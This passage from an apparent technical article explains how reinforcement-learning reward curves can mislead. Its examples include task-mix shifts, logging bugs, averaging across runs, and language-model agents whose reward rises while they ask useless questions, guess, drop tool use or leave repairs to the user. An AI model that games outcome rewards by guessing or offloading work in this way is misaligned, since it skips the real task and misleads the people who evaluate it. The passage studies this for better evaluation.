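Completion rate doesn't depend on how long episodes last, but it does depend on which tasks the agent receives. If easy tasks become rarer, the overall rate can fall even while the agent improves on both easy and hard tasks.

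| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 90% | 95% |
| Success on hard tasks | 30% | 45% |
| Share of easy tasks | 80% | 20% |
| Overall success | 78% | 55% |

The later agent is better at both easy and hard tasks, but its overall success rate is 23 points lower because the mix of tasks changed. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The reversal disappears when both agents face the same mix. Success rises 7 points, from 78 to 85 percent, if 80 percent of the tasks are easy, and 13 points, from 42 to 55 percent, if 20 percent are easy.

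A curriculum often changes the mix in this way, because it gives the agent harder tasks as the agent improves. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) swaps questions that a language model has mastered for harder ones. The training data shifted towards difficult questions while the model's performance steadily improved.

Some curricula set the success rate almost directly. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) studies training on problems from a chosen band of difficulty, measured by the current model's success rate. In the staged version, the band moves towards lower success rates as training continues. If it moved from 60–80 percent to 20–40 percent, average success on the training problems would fall from about 70 to about 30 percent, however much the model had learned.

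Zhu and Han (2026) show in *Unlocking the Unsolvable* how much difficulty alone can change a score. They selected 147 mathematics problems that a small language model had failed in all 64 attempts. A stronger model wrote solutions, and the small model received part of each one as a hint. The table gives the share of problems the small model then solved at least once in eight attempts, before any training.

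| Share of the solution in the hint | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| A quarter | 34.0% |
| Half | 53.6% |
| Three quarters | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

Zhu and Han's curriculum allows full hints at first, then lowers the limit on a problem after the model solves it with less help. A model that learned quickly would soon have to work without hints, while one that made no progress would keep its generous hints. They therefore warn against comparing training rewards between methods. They tested every model without hints on the same 200 separate problems. All four training methods reached broadly similar scores on that test by the end, although the methods with hints got there sooner.

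A curve can also mislead by hiding a real loss of skill. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained on mathematics problems of medium difficulty and then on competition problems. The training reward kept rising after the switch, but accuracy on the normal problems fell significantly. The training curve couldn't show this loss because the average no longer included the normal problems.

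A plateau under a curriculum can also be real. *MTSQL-R1* (2025) trained language models to write database queries over several turns, and also tracked their scores on a test set. Those scores rose substantially while the training samples were easy or medium, then levelled off as the samples became harder. A change in the training mix can't lower a test score directly, so the slower progress was probably real. The paper attributes it to rarer successes, which left the model with less feedback to learn from.

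Readers would benefit if papers plotted the mix of problems next to the reward. *CLPO* (2025) does this for the shares of easy, medium and hard problems in its training batches. However, its categories depend on the model's current ability, so a problem counts as easy once the model has mastered it. Success within each category may then barely change as the model improves, with most of the progress appearing as a growing share of easy problems.

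Some training programs also discard episodes according to their results. In a common method called GRPO, a language model makes several attempts at each problem and learns from the differences between the attempts' rewards. If every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns almost nothing from that problem. Such problems can make up 90 percent of a batch, according to *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025). One remedy is to replace them with new ones, which takes about ten times as many attempts when 90 percent are discarded.

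A logged average over only the remaining problems can show almost none of the model's progress. Suppose a model always solves 60 percent of the problems, never solves 30 percent, and solves the other 10 percent half the time, so its overall success rate is 65 percent. Later it always solves 80 percent, never solves 10 percent, and solves the other 10 percent half the time, which raises its overall rate to 85 percent. In both cases, the problems that stay in the log are mostly the ones it solves half the time, so the logged average stays near 50 percent.

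The mix can also vary between batches without any plan to make training harder. In *UME-R1*, Lan, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained models to match related images, videos and documents. They drew each batch from a single source, and some sources were much easier than others, so the reward curve rose and fell with the difficulty of the batches. They point out that the curve's lowest values increased during training, which suggests that the models improved on the harder batches. Separate curves for each source would be better evidence.

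### When the log itself is wrong

All the averages so far came from accurate logs, but in version 1.3 of the Gymnasium library, the log could be wrong. When the library ran several environments at once and restarted each one in the same step its episode ended, the statistics left out the first reward of every episode after an environment's first. They also recorded those episodes as one step too short. Training continued without any error message.

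*Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) demonstrated the error with a tiny environment. The reward is 1 at the first step, 2 at the second and so on, and each episode ends after five steps with a return of 15. Gou and Lu ran three episodes in each of two environments. The log contained two correct episodes and four with a return of 14 and a length of 4.

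The same mistake lowers the mean return in this log from 15 to 14.3 but raises reward per step from 3 to 86/26, or 3.3. The size of the error also depends on episode length. If every step gave a reward of 1, the recorded return would be 10 percent too low for a ten-step episode but only 0.2 percent too low for a 500-step one. Gymnasium's developers fixed the problem in version 1.4.

Gou and Lu's main experiment tested whether a learning curve would reveal such faults. They separated the program that runs the environment from the program that trains the agent, and corrupted the messages between the two. Some faults replaced an observation, action or reward with zero, the value from the previous step, or a value from another environment. Others rounded numbers, skipped steps, or added and removed episode endings. Depending on the run, a fault changed one value, a small share of values, or every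 value it could reach. Two further faults affected only the trainer's log and imitated the Gymnasium error.

The agents learned four simulated tasks: Pendulum, Hopper, HalfCheetah (a running robot), and Pusher (a robot arm that pushes an object to a goal). Each task used three random seeds. Gou and Lu applied two checks to the learning curves. The first required the logged return to rise by a set amount during training, such as 500 points on Pendulum. The second raised an alarm if the final return was more than three standard deviations from the mean of ten fault-free runs.

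Neither check worked well. When a fault affected up to a tenth of the values, the first check caught at most 10 percent of runs on any task, and the second caught at most 21 percent. Even when every value was wrong, the first check caught only 33 to 48 percent of runs. The main reason is that fault-free runs already differ a great deal. On Hopper, changing one value typically moved the final return by 197 points, but the standard deviation between seeds was 259.

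A log can even look perfect when the agent has learned nothing. The best possible return on Pendulum is zero, so when a fault set every reward to zero, the log showed a perfect score throughout. The agents' real scores were between −1,196 and −1,639. These runs still failed the first check, because the curve never rose.

Most of the faulty runs that passed the curve checks still produced normal policies. Gou and Lu tested every final policy for 50 episodes in a clean environment. Of the 728 runs with corrupted messages that had passed both checks, 723 scored no more than three standard deviations below fault-free runs. The other five were all on Pendulum, where there were too few fault-free runs to rule out chance. So the checks rarely passed an agent that had failed to learn, and the errors they missed were mostly in the record of how the agent had learned.

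Such errors still matter when researchers compare algorithms, because a reward or log fault that affects only one of two algorithms can make the difference in their logged returns look like a difference in learning. All four tasks give frequent rewards, and Gou and Lu caution that the result may not hold when rewards are rare or episodes are long. If an agent receives one reward per episode, a single wrong value could deprive it of its only feedback for that episode.

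A step ledger did catch the corrupted messages. It consists of two records. One, kept at the environment, lists every observation the environment gave, every action it received and what it returned. The other lists what the trainer sent and received. A program compares the two step by step. On the three tasks where Gou and Lu kept a ledger, it caught all 585 runs with corrupted messages and located the first wrong value in each. It raised no false alarms in 81 runs without such faults. On Pendulum, keeping the records added a median of 3 percent to training time.

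The perfect detection rate is less surprising than it sounds, because a corrupted message is by definition a difference between the two records. The experiment mainly shows that the comparison is practical and adds little overhead. The comparison can't detect a mistake inside the environment, because both records would contain it. It also missed the two faults in the trainer's log, since the messages were correct. Gou and Lu caught those with a separate list of episodes, returns and lengths kept at the environment. None of these records would correct a biased choice of episodes. In the test with ten environments, the first five results would all be accurate, but they would still usually be zeros.

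## Averaging many runs or many tasks into one curve

Averaging several runs or tasks into one curve can mislead even when the logs are accurate and include every episode. The averaged curve may rise smoothly although no agent improved smoothly, and it can hide a dip that occurred in every run.

### Ten sudden learners

Suppose ten agents train separately on the same task. Each scores 0 until it discovers how to solve the task and 1 from then on. The first agent discovers how at iteration 10, the second at iteration 20, and so on up to the tenth at iteration 100.

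| Iteration | Agents scoring 0 | Agents scoring 1 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 7 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |

The mean rises by 0.1 every ten iterations, although none of the agents learned gradually. Ten agents that each improved by 0.1 every ten iterations would produce the same means.

For sudden learners, the mean at iteration $t$ is simply the share of agents that have already jumped,

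$$\bar{s}(t) = \frac{\text{number of agents with } k_i \le t}{n},$$

where $k_i$ is the iteration at which agent $i$ jumps and $n$ is the number of agents. The slope therefore depends on how widely the jumps are spread over time, and enough sudden learners can imitate almost any curve that rises from 0 to 1. The individual scores would reveal the difference. At iteration 50, the sudden learners all score 0 or 1, while the gradual learners all score 0.5.

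The mean curve also gives a poor idea of how long an agent takes to learn. It reaches 0.9 at iteration 90, but the agents reach that score at iteration 55 on average.

Averaging can hide dips in the same way. Suppose ten agents train on the easy and hard tasks from the earlier example. The first learns the easy tasks at iteration 10, the second at iteration 20, and so on to iteration 100. Each then earns 0.5 per step for ten iterations, 0.2 for the next ten as it starts attempting the hard tasks, and 0.33 from then on. Their mean reward climbs almost evenly to 0.34, slips to 0.32 and ends at 0.33, even though every agent's reward fell by more than half from its peak.

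Now suppose a single agent masters ten tasks, one every ten iterations. Its average over tasks follows the same line as the mean of the ten agents, but a value of 0.5 now describes a real agent that solves five of the ten tasks. The slope shows how quickly the agent masters new tasks, not how it learns any one of them. If it instead masters four tasks by iteration 16 and the fifth only at iteration 60, the curve stays at 0.4 for 44 iterations. During that time the agent may be learning nothing or making progress on several tasks it can't yet solve.

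Averages over tasks can also mislead when the tasks use different scales. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* notes that the size of rewards varies wildly between Atari games. If an agent doubles its score from 10 to 20 in one game and drops from 5,000 to 4,900 in another, its mean raw score falls from 2,505 to 2,460.

### Individual animals

Psychologists have argued about group curves since at least the 1930s. William Estes made the best-known case against them in 1956. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* (Smith and Ell, 2015), Estes warned that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same mean curve, and concluded that averaged data generally can't reveal the form of individual learning.

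A group average can even suggest learning where there was none. In *Complex Population Response of Dorsal Putamen Neurons Predicts the Ability to Learn*, two monkeys chose between cues, one of which brought the most reward. Across 61 sessions, they chose the best cue in an average of 68 percent of the last 50 trials, significantly more often than chance. But the researchers found learning in only 31 sessions and none in 24. In the other 6, the monkey came to prefer a worse cue.

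Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) argued for sudden learning in animals and attributed the smooth curves in the literature to averaging. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) reports that Gallistel and colleagues plotted the cumulative number of learned responses for individual animals from several conditioning experiments. The slope of each plot, which is the current rate of responding, changed abruptly.

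Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, applied Gallistel and colleagues' method of curve fitting to individual rats that learned to approach a food dispenser. The rats often began responding late, as Gallistel and colleagues would expect, but their responding then rose relatively gradually. Each rat's data were fitted equally well by a model in which the association strengthens gradually from the first trial, but the rat doesn't respond until the association reaches a threshold. A late start in responding is therefore weak evidence that learning also started late.

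Averaging can also smooth the curve of a single animal. Deliano, Tabelow and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation*, reanalysed data from 20 gerbils that had to jump a hurdle after a sound to avoid a mild shock. Each gerbil had three sessions of 60 trials. Of the three animals whose responses they show in full, one made the transition during the first session, one around the break after it, and one during the second session. A moving window blurs such a transition, as it does in training logs. With a window of 51 trials, one of the sizes they tested, an instant improvement would look like a climb lasting about 51 trials.

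Motivation can also distort an individual's learning curve. In *Slow or sudden*, Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022) note that a thirsty animal may respond to everything early in a session, then ignore signals it understands once it has drunk enough. In their laboratory's experiments, mice learned to lick for water after one tone and to hold back after another. Early in training, the mice told the tones apart better in occasional trials with no water available than in normal trials. The researchers conclude that the mice knew the rule well before their ordinary learning curve showed it. Similarly, an agent that skips tasks it could solve scores below its ability.

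### Does averaging create the power law of practice?

People get faster with practice, but each further hour helps less. For decades, psychologists described this with a power law. The main alternative is an exponential curve, in which every trial removes the same fraction of the remaining error. Under a power law, that fraction shrinks with each trial, so learning itself seems to slow down.

Averaging can turn exponential curves into a power law. Let each learner's remaining error after $t$ trials be $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is that person's learning rate. If the rates vary between people according to an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1, the average error is

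$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\cdot 10e^{-10\lambda}\,d\lambda = \frac{10}{10+t},$$

which is a power function.

| Remaining error | Learner with a rate of 0.1 | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 7 trials | 10 trials |
| One tenth | 23 trials | 90 trials |
| One hundredth | 46 trials | 990 trials |

The average error falls more slowly over time even though no learner in this group slows down. The fast learners soon have almost no error left, so most of the remaining error comes from the slow learners.

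Data from individuals mostly favour the exponential over the power function. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* reports that when Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) examined 475 people in 24 experiments on skill learning, the exponential fitted better in more than 80 percent of individual cases. The paper found a similar pattern in forgetting, where the power function's typical error was 31 percent larger than the exponential's for individuals, but the difference was negligible when the researchers fitted one curve to everyone's data. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* cites an extensive simulation by R. B. Anderson in which averaging exponential curves also produced power functions.

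The effect extends beyond power laws. In *Dominant hand, non-dominant hand, or both*, trainees practised a surgical knot 69 times. A curve with one phase of improvement fitted most individuals best, but the group averages fitted a curve with a fast phase followed by a slow one. A mixture of fast and slow learners would produce that shape.

In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues accept that averaging produced the power law, but object that both the power law and the exponential assume steadily slowing progress. They propose a law in which improvement can start slowly, speed up and slow down again. An exponential with this kind of initial delay fit best in a clear majority of the tasks they analysed.

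Donner and Hardy's data suggest that many individual curves have no single smooth form. They analysed 25,280 curves from users of the brain-training website Lumosity, each with 500 scores on one of four tasks. A single power law fitted the average curve for every task with an $R^2$ above 0.99, but several power laws joined end to end fitted the individual curves significantly better than a single one did. Donner and Hardy interpret the joins as changes of strategy. Scores typically dropped briefly at a join and then rose above their earlier level, much like the reward of an agent that takes on harder tasks, but the average curves show no such drops.

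The number of breaks is less certain, because in simulations the procedure wrongly split 18 percent of curves that had only one piece. The analysis also included only people who had completed a task at least 500 times, so the participants were unusually persistent.

Dropout can also distort an averaged curve. In *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, the share of correct answers rose from 0.656 on students' first attempt at a pitch to 0.727 on their thirtieth. But only 11.8 percent of the practice records reached thirty attempts, so part of the late rise may have come from weaker students dropping out.

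A power law can also arise within one person. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* mentions a theory that performance depends on several memory traces, each decaying exponentially at a different rate. Combining these traces would involve the same arithmetic as averaging over people. So a power law in one person's data doesn't show that each underlying process follows a power law.

Fitting individuals also has a drawback, because one person's data are noisy. Almost fifty years after Estes's warning, Estes and Maddox (2005), in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, weigh the risks of individual fits against those of averages.

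### Lining learners up at the moment of success

If people learn suddenly but at different times, researchers can align their curves before averaging them. This produces a backward learning curve, which Smith and Ell trace to the psychologist Hayes. The researcher chooses a criterion for success, labels the block of trials in which each learner first reaches it as block 0, and averages the blocks in the same position relative to block 0. The navigation researchers used a version of this method when they started each agent's curve where its episodes first dropped below 180 steps.

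Smith and Ell demonstrate the difference by simulating 50 learners who each jump from near-chance to near-perfect accuracy. On average, the jump comes at block 50 of 100, with a standard deviation of 32 blocks. The ordinary average curve rises gradually across the experiment, but the backward curve jumps suddenly.

They then draw backward curves for two earlier experiments in which people sorted patterns into two categories. The patterns were stripes that differed in width and tilt in one experiment, and rectangles that differed in size and density of lit dots in the other. The criterion was five correct answers in a block of six, with performance staying at that level afterwards.

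| Patterns | Accuracy before criterion | Accuracy after criterion | Rise between two successive blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Rectangles | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.38 |

Chance is 0.5, so people were close to guessing until they suddenly became almost perfect.

The criterion could create such a jump. Suppose a learner always has a 75 percent chance of answering correctly. The block just before the criterion must contain at most four correct answers, or it would belong to the successful run, and the next block must contain at least five. On average, such blocks have 59 and 89 percent correct answers, so the backward curve would jump by 30 points even though the learner did not improve.

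This happens less often the longer the success has to last. The unchanging learner gets at least five answers right in about half of all blocks, so three good blocks in a row are common. The chance of twenty in a row is about four in a million.

Smith and Ell measured the distortion by simulating 676 learners with different true accuracies before and after the criterion, 10,000 times each. They required the success to last 20 blocks. An observed accuracy of 0.55 before the criterion corresponded to a true accuracy of about 0.56, and an observed accuracy of 0.96 after it corresponded to a true accuracy of about 0.96. Nearly all of the gain in the two experiments was therefore real.

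The simulation alone can't show that people learned suddenly, because every simulated learner changed at a single moment or not at all. To test gradual learning, Smith and Ell ran ALCOVE, an established model that learns in small steps, with 8,960 combinations of settings. Neither ALCOVE nor a range of other gradual-learning models reproduced the jumps in human performance. This makes sudden learning the better explanation for these two tasks, but both have simple rules that a person can discover in an instant. Backward curves also leave out anyone who never reaches the criterion, so they show how successful learners improved but not how many people succeeded.

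### Runs that differ

Runs of a reinforcement learning algorithm can differ as much as animals do. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with DQN, a widely used algorithm, on Mountain Car, where each step costs 1 point. After 100,000 steps of training, the mean return was about −425, but the returns formed two peaks, with most agents around −450 and a smaller group around −250. If every agent had been exactly at one of the peaks, about one in eight would have been in the better group. The mean corresponds to an agent slightly better than the typical one, and few agents would fit that description.

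In a smaller set of 50 runs, the mean curve matched no individual agent's curve. It was also much smoother than the curve of the median agent, the one ranked in the middle. The ups and downs of different runs cancel out when averaged, so an agent can behave erratically throughout training without this showing in the mean curve.

Rare failures are easy to miss. On PuddleWorld, another small navigation task, about 5 percent of DQN runs did extremely badly. The chance that ten runs include no such failure is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent. When they include none, the average makes the algorithm look better and more reliable than it is. Patterson and colleagues saw catastrophic failures in nearly every environment they tried. Some agents in Lunar Lander flew away from the landing site until the time limit ended the episode, and a few in Cliff World learned to jump off the cliff immediately.

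Time limits can hide this spread. Patterson and colleagues trained another algorithm on Mountain Car with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps per episode. The mean return was much better and the runs differed much less under the shorter limits. With a limit of 200, no episode can score below −200, so an agent that would need 5,000 steps to escape gets the same score as one that would need 201.

### A plateau that is part of learning

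Staggered jumps and changes in the mix of tasks can flatten a curve while learning continues, but sometimes learning does stall. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) describes how learning one part of a task can hold back learning another. This happens only when the parts compete for the same weights in the agent's network and the agent also learns from experience it produces itself, so that it learns slowly where it performs badly.

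Their smallest example has two signals and two actions. Each signal has one correct action, which earns a reward of 1. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the agent's chances of responding correctly to the two signals. The agent has separate weights for each signal and one shared weight that favours the same action whatever the signal, so a change to it that helps with one signal hurts with the other. When the agent learns in very small steps, $p_1$ changes at the rate

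$$\dot{p}_1 = 2p_1^2(1-p_1)^2 - p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2),$$

and the formula for $p_2$ is the same with the two swapped. The first term is the progress from practice on signal 1. It is tiny when $p_1$ is near zero, because an agent that almost never chooses the right action almost never gets a reward to learn from. The second term is the interference from signal 2.

Suppose the agent's chance of responding correctly is $p_1 = 0.1$ for signal 1 and $p_2 = 0.5$ for signal 2. Then $p_2$ rises at a rate of about 0.10 while $p_1$ falls at about 0.006, so the agent gets worse at the signal it already handles badly. By the time it has nearly mastered signal 2, it may have almost no chance of responding correctly to signal 1. At $p_1 = 0.01$ and $p_2 = 0.99$, the sum $p_1 + p_2$ rises at a rate of only 0.0002. If both were 0.5, the sum would rise at 0.125, more than 600 times as fast, although the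 average score is 0.5 in both cases.

The plateaus disappeared when Schaul and colleagues removed either condition, by giving the agent no shared weight or by having it learn from random actions or from the correct answers. With eight signals and eight actions, agents typically reached a first plateau after learning about three signals. Most then learned the rest one at a time, with each plateau lasting exponentially longer than the last.

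This establishes the mechanism in a very simple problem. Schaul and colleagues only suggest that it explains plateaus in Atari games, and they stress that many complex tasks show no plateaus. They also note that averaging over many runs tends to erase plateaus. Runs that start equally good at both signals are more likely to avoid the plateau, while others spend very different amounts of time in it. A smooth mean curve is therefore no evidence that individual agents never got stuck. Separate curves for each part of the task would show one part stalling while another improves.

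### What the mean across runs predicts

The mean across runs gives the expected performance of a freshly trained agent. If a new agent like those in the first example is trained for 50 iterations, its expected score is 0.5, even though its actual score will be 0 or 1. A company that trains 100 such agents and cares only about their total output should use the mean, because about 50 of them will work.

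Patterson and colleagues consider the mean sensible when most of the variation comes from chance events in the environment. It is less useful when every agent has to behave acceptably. The training time needed also depends on how the owner will use the agents. An owner who trains the original ten and keeps the best has a working agent at iteration 10, while an owner who needs all ten to work has to wait until iteration 100.

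## Language model agents whose reward rises while they do less

A reward curve can fail to show that an agent is skipping work, even when it covers only that agent on a fixed set of tasks. This happens with language model agents because their training often rewards only the final outcome.

At the end of an episode, which may take many turns, a program scores the agent's final answer, often as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The training algorithm then makes the agent's choices in that episode more or less likely. In GRPO, every choice in attempt $i$ at a problem gets the same weight,

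$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that problem.

Suppose an agent has to choose between four diagnoses and makes four attempts. In one, it asks the patient three useful questions and gets the diagnosis right. In another, it asks nothing and guesses right. The other two attempts are wrong. The reward depends only on whether the diagnosis is right, so the attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. Both correct attempts therefore get a weight of +1, and the algorithm reinforces the guess as strongly as the interview.

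### Information self-locking

In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that need to ask for information before they can answer well. They found that reward could rise while the agents' questions got no better and their use of the replies hardly improved. They call this information self-locking.

In the preference task, the agent must estimate how much a user cares about each of several movie features. It knows every movie's score on every feature. It picks a few features and two movies, and the user says whether the first movie is better on those features alone. The agent then revises its estimate of the user's weights, which starts at 0.5 for every feature. It gets a reward of 1 if its final estimate is closer to the truth than the starting guess by more than a small margin, and 0 otherwise.

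In the medical task, from the MediQ benchmark, the agent reads a short case description and a question with four possible answers. It questions a patient, played by another language model, and revises its support for each answer after every reply. It earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right.

Zou and colleagues measured asking and using answers separately.

| Task | Quality of a question | Use of the reply |
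|---|---|---|
| Preference | Whether each movie beats the other on at least one chosen feature | Change in similarity between the estimated and true weights |
| Medical | Number of new clinical facts in the reply | Change in the right answer's lead over the strongest wrong one |

If one movie is better on every chosen feature, the user will prefer it whatever the weights are, so the reply is useless.

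Training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the final outcome alone raised its reward on both tasks, but its use of replies improved only a little, and the quality of its questions stagnated or fell. In a version of the preference task with three features per comparison, the model scored 18.3 percent after training, up from 10 percent before. Its question quality averaged 0.049, meaning that only about one comparison in twenty could give it any new information. Counting turns would not reveal this problem, because an agent can fill all its turns with useless comparisons.

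The most direct test was on the medical task, where Zou and colleagues replaced every patient reply with "Unknown".

| | Real replies | Every reply "Unknown" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 41.25% | 30.50% | 10.75 points |
| Accuracy after training | 61.00% | 55.50% | 5.50 points |
| Gain from training | 19.75 points | 25.00 points | |

The agent scores higher after training, but it loses only about half as much as before training when the patient tells it nothing. Training raised accuracy by 25 points when the agent got no information from the patient, and by less than 20 when it did. Better answers from the case description alone can therefore account for the whole improvement, while the patient's replies came to contribute less. The agent also kept to its first judgement more consistently, and a measure of this rose from 78.7 to 92.8.

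The 25-point gain is much firmer evidence than the smaller loss. All four accuracies are multiples of 0.25, which suggests 400 test questions. With that many, the gain is about seven standard errors, but the difference between the two losses is only about one if the four samples are independent. Using the same questions throughout would make the comparison more precise. The paper's main results also list different accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B on this task, 39.00 percent before training and 50.50 percent after, so the "Unknown" test probably used a different setup. The claim that the agent relies less on replies therefore also needs support from the other measures.

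### Why asking and listening stall together

Zou and colleagues argue that each skill earns reward only when the agent also has the other. A good question earns no reward if the agent ignores the reply, and an agent can't learn to use replies that contain no information.

A simplified example shows how strong this effect can be. Let $q$ be the chance that the agent asks a question that would settle the case, $u$ the chance that it uses the reply correctly, and $g$ its chance of guessing right otherwise. Its expected reward is

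$$qu + (1-qu)\,g.$$

Suppose $q$ and $u$ are both 0.1 and $g$ is 0.25. Raising either $q$ or $u$ by 0.1 adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward, while raising $g$ by 0.1 adds 0.099, about 13 times as much. Training on the outcome will therefore mostly improve the agent's guesses. If $q$ and $u$ were both 0.9, better questions would raise the reward more than better guesses.

An experiment by Zou and colleagues supports the first half of the explanation. They kept the agent's questions the same but had a fixed rule or a stronger model process the replies. Reward then correlated much more strongly with question quality, so the questions had been more useful than the agent's own reward indicated.

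They also prove limits on how fast the two skills can grow. Let $I$ be how much an ideal reasoner would learn from the agent's questions, and $C$ how much the agent's own confidence in the right answer rises during an episode, counting only the increases. When both are small, one training update of size $\eta$ can raise them by at most about

$$\Delta I \le \eta\,\alpha\, C, \qquad \Delta C \le \eta\,(\beta_I I + \beta_C C),$$

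where $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ are constants that depend on the task. An agent that makes poor use of replies thus gets only a weak push towards better questions. The theorem allows a slow escape, and it relies on several assumptions, such as that harmful changes of belief don't depend on which question the agent asked.

The proposed repair, called AREW, labels individual steps as useful or useless. A question counts as useless if the patient can't answer it or the agent has already asked it. The training algorithm then moves credit from useless steps to useful ones within the same episode. In an episode with four useful and two useless steps, each useful step gains a quarter of a fixed amount and each useless step loses half of that amount. The adjustments add up to zero, and the reward for the final answer stays the same.

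With labels for both its questions and its use of replies, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 18.3 to 80.3 percent on the preference task with three features, and from 50.50 to 61.25 percent on the medical task. The size of the first gain is uncertain because training runs on that task probably vary a great deal. When the researchers flipped 10 percent of the labels at random, the score fell to 40.0 percent, but with 20 percent flipped it was 65.0. Even with half the labels flipped, which leaves no information in them, it was 30.3, well above the original 18.3.

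An agent can also leave its work to someone else. In a telecom customer-service benchmark, both the agent and a simulated user could make repairs. Under ordinary training, the early gains came largely from the agent telling the user what to do, while its own tool use declined. Tasks that required the agent to make the repair remained hard. After 70 training steps, the average reward was 0.20 with ordinary training and 0.50 with AREW.

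### Falling tool use and rising accuracy

Agents that work with images show a more extreme drop in activity. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained a model that could zoom in on parts of a picture before answering questions about the positions of objects. The model used the zoom tool in about 20 percent of episodes early in training but in only about 2 percent after 80 training steps, while its accuracy rose to 59.2 percent.

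Tool use collapsed even though Kim and colleagues had taken steps to avoid the most obvious cause, a penalty on long episodes. They left episodes that ran over the turn limit out of the update instead of counting them as failures, and they used a version of the training loss meant to remove GRPO's preference for short answers.

They also trained an agent that could never use the tool, and it reached 58.1 percent. They conclude that early tool use helps the model learn, even though it later stops using the tool. The 1.1-point difference between the two training runs is weak evidence for this, since a different random seed could easily produce it. Giving the agent extra reward for using the tool kept usage high but added little accuracy. Encouraging more varied attempts gave the best results, and tool use still declined.

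Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they use tools. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a model on different demonstrations, which contained one tool call for the first copy, two or three for the second, and at least four for the third. They then gave all three the same reinforcement learning. The copies ended with accuracies of 67.7, 67.7 and 66.2 percent, but used tools in 75, 21 and 5 percent of episodes, respectively.

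Hu and colleagues explain this with an idealized model of training on a single question. If $I$ now stands for the share of attempts that use a tool, $C$ for the accuracy of those attempts and $D$ for the accuracy of the rest, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D).$$

Tool use grows only while attempts with tools succeed more often than attempts without them. Unlike the rule for when skipping is beneficial, this comparison includes no penalty for steps, so tool use can fall even when extra steps aren't penalized.

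The decline is limited in this model because training only shifts probability towards attempts that already succeeded. If half the attempts use a tool at first, and 40 percent of the attempts with the tool succeed compared with 60 percent of those without it, tool use falls from 50 percent to 40 percent and stays there. A fall to a few percent needs a much larger gap in accuracy, or something outside the model, such as a habit that spreads from one question to others.

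### Does a better model need the tool less?

A fall in tool use may be harmless, because a model that has learned to see more in a picture at first glance has less reason to zoom in. An evaluator can check this by testing the same checkpoint with and without the tool.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, did this throughout training for two models on six sets of visual tasks. Their method separates two sources of improvement,

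$$\text{change with the tool} = \text{change without the tool} + \text{change in the tool's effect},$$

where the tool's effect is accuracy with the tool available minus accuracy without it. They found that most of the improvement was in the model itself. Training also made the tool less harmful, but it did little to help the models use the tool to fix answers they would otherwise get wrong. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to "coexist safely with tools rather than master them".

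The same calculation works for Hu and colleagues' three models, since they report accuracy both with and without tools.

| Tool calls in the demonstrations | Change with tools | Change without tools | Change in the tools' effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8.3 | +8.0 | +0.3 |
| 2 or 3 | +20.2 | +8.4 | +11.8 |
| 4 or more | +22.8 | +5.4 | +17.4 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model in the last row was 20 points less accurate with tools than without them. Training removed most of that harm, largely because the model used tools less often, so the drop in tool use was an improvement. After training, the model was still 2.7 points less accurate with tools, so using them more would help only if it learned to use them better.

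The gain from a tool can also shrink because the model fails fewer tasks without it. Ma and colleagues write the gain from tool calls as the product of three numbers: the share of tasks the model fails without the tool, how often it calls the tool on those tasks, and how often those calls lead to a right answer. If the model fails 40 percent of tasks, calls the tool on half of them and succeeds on 30 percent of those, the gain is 6 percentage points. If better visual perception cuts the failures to 20 percent and the other two numbers stay the same, the gain falls to 3 points, although the model uses the tool as well as before.

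An agent that never calls a tool will usually score about the same with and without it, so comparing the two scores doesn't show whether the tool is useless or the agent is neglecting it. To find out, the evaluator also needs to test an agent that uses the tool well on the same tasks.

Zou and colleagues' medical experiments include both comparisons. In the "Unknown" test, the model did get better at answering from the case description alone, which is consistent with the harmless reading. But the agent trained with AREW drew out more than twice as many new facts per turn (0.54 compared with 0.22) and was about 11 points more accurate. The ordinary agent was therefore failing to get useful information from the patient. The harmless reading explains even less on the preference task, because the model can't work out the user's weights by reasoning alone. Without useful replies, it can at best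 learn a better starting guess.

The case that the decline in tool use is harmless is stronger in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The zoom tool enlarges a picture the model has already seen, and giving the model a bonus for using it added little accuracy. More skilful use might still help, since a bonus can make the model call the tool more often without using it better.

### When a higher reward means fewer right answers

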